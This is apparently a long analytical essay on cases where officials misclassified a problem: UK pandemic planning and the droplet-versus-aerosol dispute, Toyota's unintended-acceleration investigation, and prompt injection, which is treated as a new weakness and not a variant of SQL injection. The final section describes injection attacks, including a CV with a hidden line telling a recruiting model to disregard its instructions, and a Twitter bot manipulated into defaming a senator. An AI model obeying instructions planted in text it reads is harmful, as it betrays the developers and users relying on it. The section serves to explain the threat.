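The officials had some good arguments. Experts throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest risk, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that preparing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. Some departments called Covid-19 a "black swan," an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks.

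Choosing the wrong virus may not have been the main mistake. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that planning for influenza did less damage than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic. If he is right, Britain would also have handled a severe influenza pandemic badly, and officials who recognized a new coronavirus would still have had a poor plan for it. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had a reason to blame a doctrine he inherited. But his point fits the strategy, which planned for up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and would be a grim policy for any virus.

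The government dropped the strategy without adapting it. On March 16, 2020, it advised people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. On March 23 it ordered most people to stay at home. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was improvised and that officials had no guidelines for it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarizes the early response as "too little, too late." The UK's four governments underestimated the threat, partly because the health department had given misleading assurances that the country was ready. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and it cites modeling that estimates this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1, 2020. That figure depends on assumptions about how people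 would have behaved. The Inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner. It rejected the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong.

### Droplets and aerosols

Infected people give off particles of saliva and mucus when they breathe, talk, sing or cough. A large particle can fly a short distance and land in someone's eye, nose or mouth. People can also inhale small particles. They can pick up the virus by touching a contaminated surface and then their face, too. Specialists traditionally called the large particles *droplets* and the small ones *aerosols*, and called diseases that spread through aerosols *airborne*.

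Large particles fall faster than small ones. In still air, a particle 100 micrometers wide (a tenth of a millimeter) drops from mouth height to the floor in about six seconds. A particle 5 micrometers wide takes more than half an hour, and air currents in an ordinary room can carry it around for longer.

For decades, health agencies drew the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 micrometers and taught that anything larger fell to the ground within one or two meters. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, put the correct line at about 100 micrometers, or perhaps as low as 60 in some conditions. A particle 100 micrometers wide has 8,000 times the volume of one 5 micrometers wide. People can inhale particles between the two sizes, which float or drift, but the official definition counted them as droplets.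 During a conversation, only drops larger than about 300 micrometers have enough momentum to reach the other person's face.

The protections people use depend on whether a disease is thought to spread by droplets or by aerosols. Against droplets and contaminated surfaces, people keep their distance, wash their hands, clean, put up screens and wear loose-fitting surgical masks. Against aerosols, they need fresh or filtered air, less time together indoors, and *respirators*, which are masks that seal against the face, such as the American N95 or the European FFP2 and FFP3. The first British Covid-19 guidance for hospitals, among the documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), used the 5-micrometer line between droplets and aerosols. It called for droplet and contact precautions, with airborne precautions added only for "aerosol generating procedures," such as putting a tube into a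 patient's windpipe.

### How the WHO and the CDC changed their position

Jimenez and colleagues trace the steps by which the WHO and the CDC accepted that the virus was airborne:

| Date | Agency | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2020 | WHO | Posted on Twitter that Covid-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called the opposite view misinformation |
| July 2020 | WHO | Accepted that airborne spread was possible but thought it unlikely, and repeated the 5-micrometer line |
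| September 2020 | CDC | Accepted airborne spread on its website, then removed the text three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO | Began promoting ventilation, without explaining the change |
| April 30, 2021 | WHO | Stated that transmission through aerosols was important, without using the word "airborne" |
| May 7, 2021 | CDC | Acknowledged that inhaling aerosols was an important route |
| December 2021 | WHO | Stated on one web page that the virus was airborne at both short and long range |

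Neither agency drew attention to these changes with a press conference or a major campaign. Around spring 2021, a senior WHO official told an interviewer that "the reason we're promoting ventilation is that this virus can be airborne," but added that the organization avoided the word. The CDC kept using "respiratory droplet" for particles that float, though most readers would take the term to mean particles that fall. As late as March 2022, the WHO almost never told the public that the virus was airborne, apart from that single web page.

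Barry Jones, a doctor who spoke for a group campaigning to protect health workers from airborne infection, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that official modelers in Britain had already advised by April 14, 2020 that the virus probably spread through aerosols, and that the line between aerosols and larger droplets was at 100 micrometers. He said the people who wrote the hospital guidance ignored them.

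In April 2024 the WHO published new terms, developed with the public health agencies of Africa, China, Europe and the United States. It now calls everything an infected person breathes or coughs out "infectious respiratory particles," which come in a continuous range of sizes with no cutoff. If someone inhales them, at any distance, the transmission is airborne. If they land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes, it is "direct deposition." Both count as transmission "through the air." The definition now depends on how the virus enters the body, and no longer on the particle's size or how far it travels. The WHO added that a risk of airborne spread at short range does not mean that every setting needs full airborne precautions, so the airborne label no longer automatically calls for the most expensive measures.

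### Where the droplet rule came from

Jimenez and colleagues explain the WHO's resistance through the history of medicine. For about two thousand years, most doctors blamed epidemics on *miasma*, or bad air. In the 19th century, researchers showed that cholera spreads through water, childbed fever on doctors' hands and malaria through mosquitoes. By 1900, the idea that disease traveled through the air looked like superstition.

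In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, published a book on how infections spread. He thought that most passed from person to person by touch or by spray at close range. He wanted people to be more careful about contact, and complained that nobody would be while they believed the air was full of germs. Chapin knew of evidence that germs could travel. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had gargled with harmless bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 meters away. But Chapin found little proof that this caused ordinary disease, and he treated that lack of evidence as a reason to discard airborne infection as a working hypothesis.

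People catch respiratory diseases most easily when they are close to a patient, and his successors took this as proof that droplets spread them. Large drops that fall within a meter or two would produce this pattern, but so would aerosols, which are most concentrated near the patient's mouth and thin out across the room like cigarette smoke. The observation therefore does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Alexander Langmuir, who later ran the CDC's epidemiology branch, worked on disease in military barracks during the Second World War. He reasoned that reducing crowding would prevent droplet infections but not airborne ones. When fewer soldiers fell ill in less crowded barracks, he concluded that droplets were responsible.

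In 1934 the engineer William Wells, who worked at Harvard with his wife, the physician Mildred Wells, published the correct dividing line, about 100 micrometers, between droplets that fall quickly and smaller ones that can float in the air. Their opponents accused them of trying to revive the miasma theory. In the Wellses' early trials, ultraviolet lamps killed germs in the upper air of schoolrooms and greatly reduced measles. Later studies by others had mixed results, apparently because the children also spent hours together in places without lamps, such as school buses.

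In 1962, Wells finally persuaded the medical profession that one disease, tuberculosis, spreads through the air. For two years, he and his colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. A second group received air from the ward that had been treated with ultraviolet light, and none of those animals caught the disease. Nobody had done a comparable experiment for droplets. A review that appeared as the pandemic began found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease. Specialists still assumed droplets by default and accepted airborne spread only when they had ruled out everything else. They did not accept it for measles and chickenpox until the 1980s.

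The 5-micrometer cutoff for airborne particles also seems to come from tuberculosis. The bacterium has to reach the deepest part of the lung, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometers get there. In the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only disease that specialists accepted as airborne, somebody apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. Later guidance repeated the mistake.

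At least five of the paper's 23 authors, including Jimenez, Linsey Marr and Lidia Morawska, were parties to the dispute, having published articles in 2020 urging health agencies to take airborne transmission seriously. The team searched systematically only for literature in English, though it says it also looked for studies that contradicted its view. Anyone can check the physics and the experiments, but the explanation of motives is weaker. The team suggests, for instance, that some authorities wanted to save face, though the evidence it quotes is a private remark by one unnamed government adviser. The history also can't be the whole explanation, because in February 2020 some Chinese officials, who had inherited much the same science, were already describing the virus as airborne.

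### The case for caution

When the WHO made its announcement in March 2020, the evidence on transmission was thin. Investigators had traced most infections to close contact, which fits either route. Some of the WHO's advisers expected an airborne disease to spread about as fast as measles, and Covid-19 did not. Jimenez and colleagues reply that tuberculosis is airborne and less contagious than Covid-19. A WHO-commissioned review of airborne spread considered only whether researchers had detected live virus in the air. Jimenez and colleagues object that nobody has done that for measles, chickenpox or tuberculosis either. Both replies convincingly show that the WHO's tests were poor, but they don't by themselves show that the virus was airborne.

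The stronger evidence came from infections such as those in quarantine hotels, where people caught the virus from guests they had never met. Droplets could hardly explain this, so a few well-documented cases were enough to refute the statement that the virus was not airborne. They are much weaker evidence of how often it spreads that way. Jimenez and colleagues conclude that aerosols are the predominant route, but a specialist could accept the hotel cases and still think that most people caught Covid-19 from droplets or touch at close range. The argument over whether droplets or aerosols dominate has largely concerned close-range infections, where the two are difficult to tell apart.

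Officials also worried about supplies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) reports that protective equipment was particularly scarce at the start of the pandemic. Staff need training and individual fit tests before a respirator protects them properly. An evidence document submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists these, along with supply chains and supervision, as conditions for using respirators more widely. Airborne precautions in a hospital can also require special rooms that keep air from escaping. If an agency had called the virus airborne, it would have been asking hospitals for resources they did not have.

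The shortage of respirators justified rationing them, but not telling people that the virus wasn't airborne. The WHO could have announced that the virus might be airborne and that hospitals should keep respirators for the most dangerous work. Opening a window costs almost nothing, so a false alarm would have done much less harm than a miss. It therefore made sense to open windows even for someone who thought airborne spread fairly unlikely.

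A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) defended Britain's reliance on the WHO and argued that particle size is not a helpful measure, because transmission depends on many environmental conditions. The WHO's 2024 terminology partly supports this, since it has no size cutoff. But British guidance had used such a cutoff to decide when staff needed a respirator.

Specialists still disagree about how much respirators help. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Inquiry's lawyer recalled that Susan Hopkins, a senior official at the UK Health Security Agency, had testified the day before that there was only weak evidence that FFP3 respirators protect staff better than surgical masks. The lawyer wondered why, in that case, the guidance had recommended respirators for some procedures and surgical masks for everything else. If the evidence is weak, it does not justify that rule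 either. After the Inquiry's third report, the British Occupational Hygiene Society published *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, in which critics complain that the Inquiry asked for more research on respirators instead of recommending them.

### What the wrong label changed

Some of the advice was right for the wrong reason. Keeping away from infected people reduces exposure to aerosols as well as droplets, much as spraying against mosquitoes in New York in 1999 was the right response to both the suspected virus and the actual one. This probably prolonged belief in the droplet explanation, because officials saw infections fall after telling people to keep their distance.

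The rest of the advice followed from the droplet explanation and did less good. People disinfected surfaces, and schools spent billions of dollars on clear plastic screens between desks, which some research suggests can increase transmission. Jimenez and colleagues argue that an earlier change would have led agencies to recommend masks sooner, insist on better fit and filtering, and have people wear them indoors even when they could keep their distance. Agencies would also have encouraged people to meet outdoors and spent more on ventilation. The paper doesn't estimate how many lives this would have saved, and any estimate would be uncertain because many people wore masks and opened windows whatever the WHO called the virus.

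Hospital staff wore respirators for procedures classed as aerosol-generating and surgical masks for ordinary bedside care. Later studies found that patients often give off more aerosol by breathing, talking and coughing than many of those procedures produce. Modern hospitals also tend to have good ventilation, so infection specialists working there saw fewer airborne infections than they would have in a school or restaurant.

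The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's third report, published in March 2026, found that the initial guidance was flawed. According to its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, future guidance should assume that a virus can spread by any plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule that route out. This would reverse Chapin's default. Hallett (2026) also recommends that experts on how viruses travel join the clinicians who write the guidance. A cautious default is hard to follow in the first weeks of a pandemic, when respirators are scarcest and officials know least about the routes. Hospitals could follow it only if they had stored respirators and tested how they fit in advance, and Hallett recommends that governments train more people to do the testing.

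### Measuring the three delays

| First filing | Evidence against it | Official change | Matching response | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia of no identified type (China) | December 31, 2019 | January 9, 2020: a new coronavirus | January 23, 2020: lockdown of Wuhan | 9 days | 14 days |
| An epidemic to manage under the influenza strategy (UK) | January 20, 2020 | March 23, 2020: stay-at-home order | May 28, 2020: national contact tracing in England | 63 days | 66 days |
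| A disease of droplets and surfaces (WHO) | March 28, 2020 | April 30, 2021: aerosols important | November 2020: advice on ventilation | 398 days | Minus 5 to 6 months |

The lag in identifying the virus would be 32 to 39 days if counted from the first reported patients, in early December. But in those weeks each doctor had only a few unusual patients, and nobody could have identified a new disease from a single patient. The response also depended on whether the virus spread between people. Officials did not confirm that it did until January 20, and they closed off Wuhan three days later.

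For the influenza strategy, the earliest reasonable date to start counting the lag is January 20, when officials knew that a coronavirus was spreading from person to person but not that it would cause a pandemic. The lag is only 12 days if counted from March 11, when the WHO first called Covid-19 a pandemic. The end date, March 23, is also a matter of judgment, because the government never announced that it had dropped the strategy. The advice of March 16 was partly in line with the strategy, which had allowed for asking people to stay at home, but a legal order for almost the whole population was not in line with it.

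The droplet lag starts on the day of the WHO's announcement, though there was some evidence of airborne spread before that. It could instead be measured from July 2020, when Morawska and a colleague published an appeal backed by more than 200 scientists, which makes it just under ten months. If the lag ends only when the agency uses the word "airborne", it ends in December 2021, about 21 months after the announcement. The ventilation advice came before the official change, but the guidance for British hospital staff changed eight and a half months after the WHO had accepted that aerosols were important. On January 17, 2022, during the omicron wave, new guidance told hospitals to make respirators available to all relevant staff wherever a risk assessment called for it, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The WHO gave up the 5-micrometer line only in its terms of April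 2024, four years after it had told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne.

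## Toyota's unintended acceleration: a new cause suspected, familiar ones mostly found

In New York, at the Federal Reserve and during Covid-19, officials kept a familiar explanation for too long. With Toyota, the error was mostly the opposite. Many drivers, safety advocates and members of Congress suspected that faulty electronics were making cars speed up on their own. In February 2011, NASA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, reported that they had found no such fault behind the dangerous incidents, and the causes they could identify had been around for decades.

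### The crash near San Diego

On August 28, 2009, a Toyota-built Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer ran out of control at very high speed near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes an accelerator pedal that the fire after the crash had melted onto an unfastened rubber floor mat from a larger model. Three days before the crash, another customer had complained that the same car raced ahead until he freed the pedal from the mat.

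The driver's attempts to stop had badly burned the brakes. An engine supplies the vacuum that makes a brake pedal easy to press, but it supplies little when the throttle is wide open. After a driver pumps the brakes a few times, the pedal takes much more force to press, and at highway speed the brakes can overheat.

NHTSA already knew about this danger. In March 2007 it had opened an investigation after only five complaints, because they were unlike any it had seen. Drivers had accelerated on purpose, but when they took their foot off the pedal, the car kept going at full power, sometimes for miles. Toyota recalled the mats that year. After San Diego, NHTSA decided that the shape of the pedal was also at fault, and in October 2009 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to change it. In January 2010 Toyota added 1.1 million vehicles to that recall and recalled 2.3 million, many of them the same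 cars, for pedals that could stick. Congressional committees held seven hearings in the next four months. At one, David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, described how he had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing electrical faults.

### Four explanations

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. From the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry used sensors on the pedal, a computer and a small motor instead. Investigators therefore had three familiar explanations and one new one:

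| Explanation | Typical incident | What it should leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| A floor mat traps the pedal | The driver accelerates hard on a highway, lets go, and the car keeps going | A mat out of place, overheated brakes |
| The pedal sticks | The car is slow to ease off when the driver does | A stiff or slow pedal |
| The driver presses the wrong pedal | The car leaps forward while parking, and the brakes seem to fail | Undamaged brakes, no sign of braking |
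| The electronics or software fail | The throttle opens by itself, at any speed | Perhaps a trouble code in the car's computer, perhaps nothing |

The new explanation could account for almost any incident, which made it hard to test. It was least convincing for the most common kind, in which a car surges from a standstill or a crawl and the driver reports braking without effect. NHTSA's tests found that a Camry's brakes can hold the car against full engine power on the first press. For the driver's account to be right, the throttle and the brakes would have to fail at the same moment, and the brakes would then have to recover without leaving a trace. If the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, that one mistake would explain both the surge and the apparent brake failure. In New York, by contrast, a new explanation, a single unknown virus, would have removed the need for a coincidence.

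### The Audi precedent

NHTSA had faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s. Owners of the Audi 5000 reported unintended acceleration at a rate of 556 per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all cars, according to the National Research Council's *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter of a 2012 report. The rate stayed high after two recalls that changed the pedals. In November 1986, *60 Minutes* broadcast "Out of Control," a segment about the car.

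Government engineers tested the Audi's mechanical and electronic systems and found no combination of failures that could open the throttle, disable the brakes and leave no evidence. They concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, and looked for reasons why Audi drivers did so more often. The seat and pedals were laid out differently from those of comparable American cars, and many of the drivers were new to the car. A defect in the electronic device that regulated idling speed also made the engine surge. The surges were too weak to explain the crashes, but the engineers thought they might have startled some drivers into pressing the accelerator.

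In 1989 the same research center studied ten makes of car and reached much the same conclusion in a report known as the Silver Book. The most useful remedy was a lock that prevents a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake. As carmakers adopted it in the 1990s, reports of cars surging in driveways and parking lots fell substantially.

The Audi case justified suspecting the drivers first. It also gave NHTSA a rule for sorting complaints, which treated a low-speed surge with unexplained brake failure as a pedal error. The Research Council accepted the rule as a way to allocate investigators' time, but warned the agency to keep looking for car features that lead drivers to press the wrong pedal.

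### Complaints that rise with publicity

Critics pointed to the number of complaints. NHTSA received 426,911 complaints of all kinds between January 2000 and March 5, 2010. It searched them by keyword, read each result, and counted about 9,700 reports of unintended acceleration in cars of model years 1998 to 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas.

Of the Toyota complaints, 71% arrived after the recall of October 2009, including 43% in February and March 2010, around the hearings. Complaints had also jumped after news in March 2004 that NHTSA was investigating Toyota's electronic throttles. Complaints would surge after a recall whether the cars were getting worse or owners had merely learned where to complain, so the surge is little evidence for either explanation over the other.

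The dates of the incidents are more informative. Over the decade, 64% of people who complained did so within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of those reporting unintended acceleration did so within a month, and 26% reported incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose too.

Reports of deaths followed the same pattern. In the almost ten years before the October 2009 recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal Toyota crashes, covering 15 deaths. By the end of 2010 it had 75, covering 93 deaths, and 22 of the 75 concerned cars without electronic throttles. NHTSA traced only one of the 75, the San Diego crash, to a fault in the vehicle. It also traced one fatal crash that nobody had reported to it to a vehicle fault. For many of the others, it had too little evidence to say either way.

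The better question is whether complaints rose when a model got the electronic throttle. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the regulator, cited an analysis that found statistically significant increases. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no consistent pattern, with small increases in some models and slight declines in others. Even a real increase might not come from the electronics. When the Camry got its electronic throttle in 2002, its two pedals also moved closer together, and pressing the accelerator began to feel more like pressing the brake. Both changes could lead more drivers to press the wrong pedal, though NHTSA had no evidence that they did.

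### How NASA tested for an electronic fault

NASA's team of 33 engineers and scientists began by assuming that the electronics had a flaw and tried to find it. This helped guard against missing a new cause, because under NHTSA's sorting rule an incident could be put down to electronics only if nothing else explained it. Toyota gave the team its designs and source code. NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry, which shared parts with both earlier and later versions.

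The pedal's two sensors each send the computer a voltage. If the voltages are inconsistent with each other, the computer stores a trouble code and lets the throttle open only slightly. NASA identified two hypothetical ways the throttle could open despite this protection. In one, two electrical faults would together imitate a foot on the pedal. In the other, the main processor's software would open the throttle by mistake and the backup processor would not detect the error.

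The two faults would need almost exact electrical resistances and would have to occur in the right order. Near misses should be far more common, and each would store a code, so NASA and NHTSA searched for them in the warranty records of 3.4 million Camrys with electronic throttles. They found only 404 repair claims involving codes for the pedal signals, compared with 831 complaints of unintended acceleration in Camrys of the same years. If pairs of faults had caused many of those incidents, the claims should have far outnumbered the complaints. Warranty records miss repairs on older cars, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

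NASA found one of the two faults in a real pedal, where a *tin whisker*, a hairlike crystal that grows from tin plating, had partly connected the two sensors. The car hesitated and then jerked forward when the driver pressed the accelerator, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle. Pedals that had not failed had whiskers in similar places. So people had some basis for suspecting the electronics, but the known fault caused a milder problem than the one drivers feared.

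To test the second route, the team examined more than 280,000 lines of software with programs that search for errors, and modeled how the throttle controls behaved. It found no path to a large throttle opening. It also exposed six cars, bought from people who had complained, to radio fields of 100 volts per meter or more, compared with about 30 in a typical certification test. Some of the cars slowed or stalled, but none accelerated. Engineers could raise the engine speed only by feeding a strong signal directly into the two pedal wires, which would not happen in normal use.

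The software result is weaker than the wiring result, because a software error might leave no fault code and no near misses to count. Cars kept no record of what the software was doing before an incident. NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that a lack of proof that the system had caused unintended acceleration "does not vindicate the system."

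### What the crash recorders showed

Many newer cars have an event data recorder, which stores readings from the seconds before a crash. In 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers or others had alleged unintended acceleration. It could not get a usable recording from six, and 12 turned out to involve something else. Of the remaining 40, one had a trapped pedal. NHTSA attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, or in one case apparently both pedals. In 29 of them, the driver never touched the brake, and in six more, the driver braked only in about the last second. Drivers aged 65 or over accounted for 24.

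This is the best direct evidence against a widespread electronic fault, but it has limits. The recorder's accelerator reading comes from the pedal's sensors, so a sensor fault could look like a pressed pedal. The brake reading is more convincing because it comes from a separate switch. Even a random sample of 40 would miss a cause of 7% of such crashes about one time in 20, and this sample was not random, because NHTSA chose cars it could reach. The 2005 Camry, which NASA studied most closely, recorded no pre-crash data.

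### Objections to the study

Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota* reported that Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood had announced "the verdict is in" and said high-speed acceleration in Toyotas had no electronic cause. NASA was more cautious, saying it had not found electronics to be a likely cause but not claiming to have ruled them out. In May 2011, Safety Research & Strategies complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the agencies reached their conclusions. The objection was fair because the published reports left out material that Toyota considered confidential.

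A National Research Council committee of 16 experts agreed in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012) that NHTSA was justified in closing the investigation. But the committee found it "troubling" that the agency needed NASA to answer the questions convincingly, particularly as electronic throttles were simple compared with what carmakers were about to introduce. NHTSA had rejected the electronic explanation in 2004 and turned down four more petitions between 2005 and 2009. The agency was probably right about most of the incidents, but people who doubted that it understood electronics had little reason to believe it.

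The strongest challenge came in an Oklahoma court in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had left a highway and crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could halt the part of the program that controlled the throttle. Because some of the safety checks ran in the same part, he said, the throttle could stay open without the computer recording a trouble code. He also said the main memory lacked the error correction that NASA had counted among the car's safeguards. Toyota blamed the driver. The jury awarded $3 million and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

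Barr's testimony weakens NASA's conclusion about the software, because he described a way it could fail that NASA's team had not found. It does not show that the fault occurred in Bookout's car, which kept no record that could settle the question. The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not in that one crash. A software fault also cannot explain most of the complaints. Where the starting speed was known, 85% of reported Toyota crashes began from a standstill or below 15 miles per hour, compared with 84% for all manufacturers. A fault peculiar to Toyota's software would be unlikely to produce the same pattern as that seen across all manufacturers.

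Trapped and sticking pedals are therefore established causes, and drivers pressing the wrong pedal almost certainly caused most of the low-speed crashes. Whether software caused a few of the others is still unsettled.

In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation by the US Justice Department. It admitted misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. In 2009 it had assured customers that its recall dealt with the root cause, though it knew that models outside the recall could trap a pedal and that some pedals stuck. Prosecutors established that Toyota had concealed familiar mechanical defects, not electronic ones.

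### What the suspicion cost

The study took ten months and the time of dozens of specialists, and NHTSA acquired 20 Camrys for testing. With millions of Toyotas on the road, the study was worth that effort even to an official who thought an electronic fault unlikely. It followed the main recalls, so it did not delay them.

The earlier investigations probably distracted NHTSA more. Between 2003 and 2009 it investigated unintended acceleration in Toyotas eight times. Six of these investigations began with petitions from outsiders, mostly about the electronic throttle, and none of the six led to a recall. NHTSA opened the other two after reviewing complaints itself, and both led to recalls, for pedals caught by floor mats and by a loose trim panel. The comparison is a little unfair to the petitioners, because NHTSA closed the last petition on the ground that a recall already covered the problem.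 Still, in a survey for the 2007 investigation, 35 of about 600 Lexus owners reported that a mat had interfered with the pedal, and many did not know how to switch off a moving car with a start button. Both dangers were known and cheap to fix, and both contributed to the San Diego crash two years later.

Publicity also made complaints, the agency's main source of warnings, harder to interpret. Complaints of every kind rose from about 38,000 in 2009 to more than 65,000 in 2010, and NHTSA's staff read each one to look for new defects.

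Software called *brake override* could help even before the cause was known. It cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. This helps with a trapped or sticking pedal, and NASA considered it a broad defense against electronic and software faults too. NHTSA had pressed Toyota to install the software in cars with start buttons as part of the 2009 recall, before NASA began its study. It does not help a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake.

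## Prompt injection: an AI weakness filed under an old software flaw

Prompt injection is a weakness in software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone plants instructions in a text that the software is only supposed to read, and the software follows them. The programmer who named the weakness in 2022 took the name from SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that security specialists knew how to fix. Many of them expected a similar fix for prompt injection, but nobody has found one. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the comparison was dangerous. Specialists had mistaken a new problem for a familiar one, the reverse of the Toyota case, in which many people suspected a new cause although the causes were mostly familiar.

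### SQL injection and its cure

Websites keep their records in databases, which programs usually query in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks a visitor for a name and looks up the matching account. A careless programmer writes the beginning of the command, adds whatever the visitor typed, and sends the result to the database as one piece of text. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, nothing marks it as the visitor's, so the database runs it. An attacker can sometimes copy or change a whole database through one field on a web page.

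The fix is a *parameterized query*. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database treats the text as a value whatever it contains, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type. If someone types SQL into the name field, the database looks it up as a name and finds no match.

SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's statement of December 8, 2025. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of data theft, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C, who wrote the statement and signs his posts this way, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

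### Hidden text in a CV

The NCSC statement illustrates prompt injection with software for recruiters. The software gives a language model instructions to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for an interview, and the model may do it. Specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

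As with SQL injection, a developer has joined trusted text to a stranger's text, and the stranger's text has taken effect as a command. The natural remedy would be a parameterized prompt, with separate slots for the instructions and the CV, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing inside the sequence marks one part as the developer's instructions. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the CV as data, and AI companies can do so by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions. But the labels are just more text in the same sequence, and the model has only learned to respect them, so a differently worded CV might still succeed. A database can't run the value in a parameterized query as a command, however the attacker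 words it.

The two flaws therefore have different causes, even though they look alike from outside. SQL injection is the programmer's mistake, because the database keeps commands separate from values and the programmer failed to use that separation. A developer who builds on a language model has no such separation to use.

### Four days in September 2022

On May 3, 2022, the security company Preamble privately reported to OpenAI that text could divert its GPT-3 language model from its task. Preamble made the report public on September 22 in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). According to David C, people first reported the problem as command execution, a familiar flaw in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

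By the time Preamble published, the weakness had a different name. On September 11, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 obeyed a sentence it was supposed to translate. The next day Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. Willison, who had helped create a widely used tool for building websites, called SQL injection "the obvious parallel" and explained how parameterized queries prevent it. In the same post, he wrote that the solution to prompt injection might look similar, but that he had "no idea how feasible" it would be with a language model.

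He later added a reader's observation that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the instructions and the input separately, and that attacks through the input still worked. This tested the category directly, because the known cure for a class of flaw should work on any flaw in that class. One failure is modest evidence that a flaw is new, since a first attempt at a cure may be badly made. If, to use invented numbers, first attempts fail for 30% of familiar flaws and 90% of new ones, the likelihood ratio is three. One failure then raises the probability that the flaw is new from 10% to 25%, and three independent failures raise it to 75%.

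Specialists could explain this failure without waiting for more. On September 16, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but not this one. He quoted an engineer known as glyph, who argued that fixes for the older attacks work by correcting syntax errors. Ordinary language has no formal syntax to correct, so "Prompt injection isn't an error!" By then people were attacking a company's Twitter bot for fun, and had made it accuse a senator of being a serial killer.

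On the same day, the technology site Hackaday (2022) introduced prompt injection under the heading "What's Old is New Again" and opened by asking what it had in common with SQL injection. The comparison and the main objection to it were published within four days of each other. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his first post saying that parameterized prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

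### What the comparison gained and cost

The name made the problem easy to explain to web developers, who already knew that a stranger's text could turn into a command. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of security risks, now ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. The problem would probably have taken longer to reach that rank under an unfamiliar name.

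The name also led people to expect a complete fix. Willison discussed this 14 months after he coined it, in RedMonk's interview *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. In web security, he said, someone usually finds a flaw, works out the fix and tells everyone, and then people move on. With prompt injection, he could find the hole in someone's application but could not tell them what to change. David C noticed that many colleagues with experience of web security wrongly assumed the two flaws were conceptually similar, though he gives no count.

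Writers could keep comparing prompt injection to SQL injection even while reporting evidence against the comparison. On August 30, 2023, the NCSC published David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, which reported research suggesting that a language model inherently cannot tell an instruction from the data that accompanies it. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security firm Malwarebytes, covered the warning in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The article described prompt injection as "not very different" from attacks such as SQL injection, then explained in the next sentence that it is different because models can't tell instructions from data. New York health officials did something similar in 1999, when they learned that St. Louis encephalitis had not killed birds elsewhere but still kept it as the diagnosis for the human patients.

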